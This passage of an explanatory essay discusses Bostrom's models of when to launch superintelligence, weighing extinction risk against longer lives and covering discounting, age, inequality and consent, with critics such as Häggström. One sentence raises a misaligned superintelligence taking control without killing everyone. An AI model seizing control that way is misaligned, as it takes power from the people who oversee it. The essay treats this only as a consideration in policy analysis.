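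Even a little concern for future generations greatly changes the timing model's answer. A reader reran the model for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the initial risk of extinction is 20% and falls by 10% a year, purely self-interested people should launch after eight months, while these slightly generous people should wait 11 years. Waiting that long would reduce the chance of extinction at launch from about 19% to 6%, and they could still expect to live about 1,000 years. In every case the reader calculated for such people, the best delay was at least four years. This is probably the best objection to using the paper as a guide to policy, because the reader kept nearly everything in the model and still got a very different answer.

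### Would greater wealth be worth the risk?

The economist Charles Jones has studied a similar choice about economic growth rather than longer life. According to Bostrom's summary, Jones argued in 2016 that safety can be a luxury good, because rich people get little from further consumption but still value extra years of life. So, as a society gets richer, it may do better to restrain growth or direct research towards saving lives.

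In a 2024 article, Jones applied this reasoning to AI. In his model, a planner who wants to maximize total welfare decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of causing extinction. The best length of time depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

For example, suppose a year of life is worth 10 units at today's income. If every doubling of income adds 1 unit, ten doublings raise the value to 20, and someone who cares only about the value of each year could accept up to a 50% risk of death to get them. If the first doubling adds 1 unit and each later one adds half as much as the one before, ten doublings raise the value only to about 12. The highest acceptable risk is then 17%, and further doublings would barely raise it.

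Extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra wealth does, if they lose it at all. In Jones's model, the planner therefore accepts much more total risk if AI lowers death rates as well as making people richer. So the case for taking a large risk depends far more on medicine than on wealth. Someone who expects AGI to make people rich but not to extend their lives has much less reason to oppose a delay.

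### How certain are the extra years?

No one has shown that superintelligence would stop ageing. If it added only 20 years of life instead of 1,360, the best wait at *k* = 0.1 and a 50% initial risk would rise from 9.5 years to 20. A lifespan of a million years would shorten the 9.5-year wait only to about nine. The formula therefore doesn't support one reader's view that such a lifespan would make an immediate launch best in all but extreme cases. Once the possible gain in lifespan is large enough, nearly all that matters is the chance of living to receive it, which people can improve by waiting.

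A second doubt is whether people need superintelligence to live longer. Bostrom argues that if people became confident that deaths from ageing would fall by 90% within five years without AGI, they might prefer to launch it in 50 years, when it would be much safer. Waiting that long would then carry about the same risk of death as a ten-year wait does today. A critic fairly complains that the paper gives no probability for such a breakthrough, although it would change the answer more than most of what the paper does measure. Bostrom replied that progress against ageing has been slow so far and that weaker AI might speed it up, which would be another reason to pause as late as possible.

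Readers also brought up cryonics, the freezing of bodies or brains in the hope that later medicine can revive them. If it worked, people who died during a pause might not lose everything. Bostrom thinks there is some chance that present methods preserve enough for revival, but hardly anyone uses them.

The extra years could also be bad. Several readers feared that a few people in control of superintelligence would keep everyone else in permanent servitude. The paper's models don't allow for this, because life after a successful launch always has a positive value. If there is a 10% chance of living 1,400 years that are as bad as the hoped-for years would be good, the highest acceptable risk of extinction falls from 97% to 77%. But Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might take control without killing everyone. The limit applies only to extinction, so people might rationally accept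 a higher risk of misalignment.

### Discounting and attitudes to risk

Few people value a year of life in the 31st century as highly as next year. Economists represent this with a discount rate. At 3%, a good year is worth about 3% less for each year a person has to wait for it. Most of the 1,400 years are then worth almost nothing, and the highest acceptable risk in the launch-or-never model drops from 97% to 44%.

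Impatience can also make people want to launch sooner. If life after AGI would be much better, they don't want to wait for the improvement. In the timing model, with a 50% initial risk that falls by 10% a year, the best waits are:

| Discount rate | If life after AGI is as good as now | If it is twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.4 years | 9.2 years |
| 1.5% | 10.4 years | 7.7 years |
| 3% | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
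| 5% | 12.5 years | 5.7 years |

Discounting the future favors a later AGI launch for people who hope mainly for longer lives, but an earlier one for people who hope for better lives. Knowing only that someone discounts the future therefore doesn't show which policy suits them.

Bostrom also allows for caution, since few people would flip a coin to decide between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. He uses a typical estimate of this caution from health economics, which lengthens the 6.7-year wait in the table to 8.4 years. But a person with that level of caution would accept the same gamble if the chance of survival were just over 60%. Many people would surely refuse, so Bostrom may still understate how cautious they are. Häggström suspects that ordinary people would find it absurd to be asked what risk of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for a thousand-year life.

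People might change their minds with more thought, as patients sometimes do about surgery. But Häggström warns that overriding people's stated wishes for their own good becomes very hard to defend when the treatment has a high chance of killing everyone.

### Old and young, rich and poor

Old people lose the most from a delay. In the timing model with *k* = 0.1 and a 50% risk, someone with ten years left should want to launch within about a month, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait 13 years. Even 13 years is too short for most young people, because the model spreads their risk of death evenly over their lives. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that the model assumes for everyone after a launch, so that person loses very little by waiting a decade or two.

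People who are sick or in misery also have more to gain and less to lose from an early launch. Bostrom argues that a society that gives priority to the worst off should therefore accept an earlier date than a simple average would give. The same argument applies to people in poor countries, who on average are younger but still have fewer years left to live than people in rich countries.

People's concern for their families complicates this. A grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they might accept an earlier one for hers. Bostrom thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. That is plausible for relatives who are alive today, but a wish to benefit grandchildren who haven't been born yet isn't offset by any wish of theirs, and the person-affecting view doesn't count it.

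Some people think that someone who reaches 70 has had a full life and that later years add little. On this view, the young have the stronger claim because a failed launch could deprive them of decades that the old have already had, so society should wait longer. Bostrom replies that old age seems less valuable mainly because it brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. Even now, most old people want to go on living. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

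The argument on behalf of the poor also assumes that they would get the treatment. A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* suggested that perhaps only the world's 3,000 billionaires would live to 1,400. The average person's life expectancy would then rise by less than five hours, and the highest acceptable risk would be about one in 80,000. A less extreme case is more troubling. If only a tenth of the world's population got the long lives, average life expectancy would still rise at any risk below 77%, even though the other nine tenths would face that risk for no benefit.

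Bostrom sets such questions aside in the paper. New medicines often become cheap, and a superintelligence that could cure ageing might also make the cure easy to produce. But a cure that reached poor countries 30 years late would miss many of the people whose early deaths were meant to justify moving fast. Anyone who argues for speed on behalf of the poor should therefore also want a commitment on access before the superintelligence is launched.

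### Who may accept the risk for everyone?

People cannot opt out of superintelligence the way a patient can refuse surgery. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who asks the passengers whether to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Unlike the driver, AI companies have asked almost none of the eight billion people their products could put at risk.

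Replying to a similar objection on LessWrong, Bostrom said the analysis can help people decide, regardless of who should make the decision. A surgeon also has to estimate the odds before a patient can give informed consent. This is a good defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't settle who may act on the result.

Häggström accepts that no large engineering project could go ahead if each person had a veto. He asks instead for democratic consent, after elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his reply to Bostrom, he sets the minimum at a solid majority of the world's population.

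In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Decker objects that people often endanger one another without permission. Drivers sometimes hit pedestrians, and anyone who goes out with a cold might infect others. If imposing a risk isn't always wrong, the argument has to be about how large the risk is. Häggström would agree up to a point, since he says he wouldn't object to a traffic manoeuvre with a negligible chance of a fatal accident. But the risk from superintelligence would be far larger than the risk from driving, and a few companies would also be choosing it for everyone. Most drivers are pedestrians at times, so they share the dangers of traffic as well as its benefits, and the law limits how they drive.

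The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept up to a 2% chance that continued AI development causes extinction, since AI might also save people from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If 35 releases each carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would be more likely than not to die out.

People who delay AGI also impose that delay on others, including patients who might have been cured and didn't agree to wait. One LessWrong reader compared a government that blocks AI progress to a gunman who stops a surgeon from operating. Another replied that slowing medical progress withholds a benefit, which is less serious than causing harm, and that the disease is what kills the patient. Bostrom's critics can also point out that surgery endangers only the patient, whereas AGI could kill everyone.

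Both comparisons have some merit, which makes a vote more attractive than leaving the choice to philosophers or companies. But future people can't vote, and they would lose the most from extinction. A majority of the living could approve a launch that was good for them on average and disastrous for everyone who might have lived later. A fair procedure would need to protect future people, for example with a limit on extinction risk that a simple majority couldn't raise.
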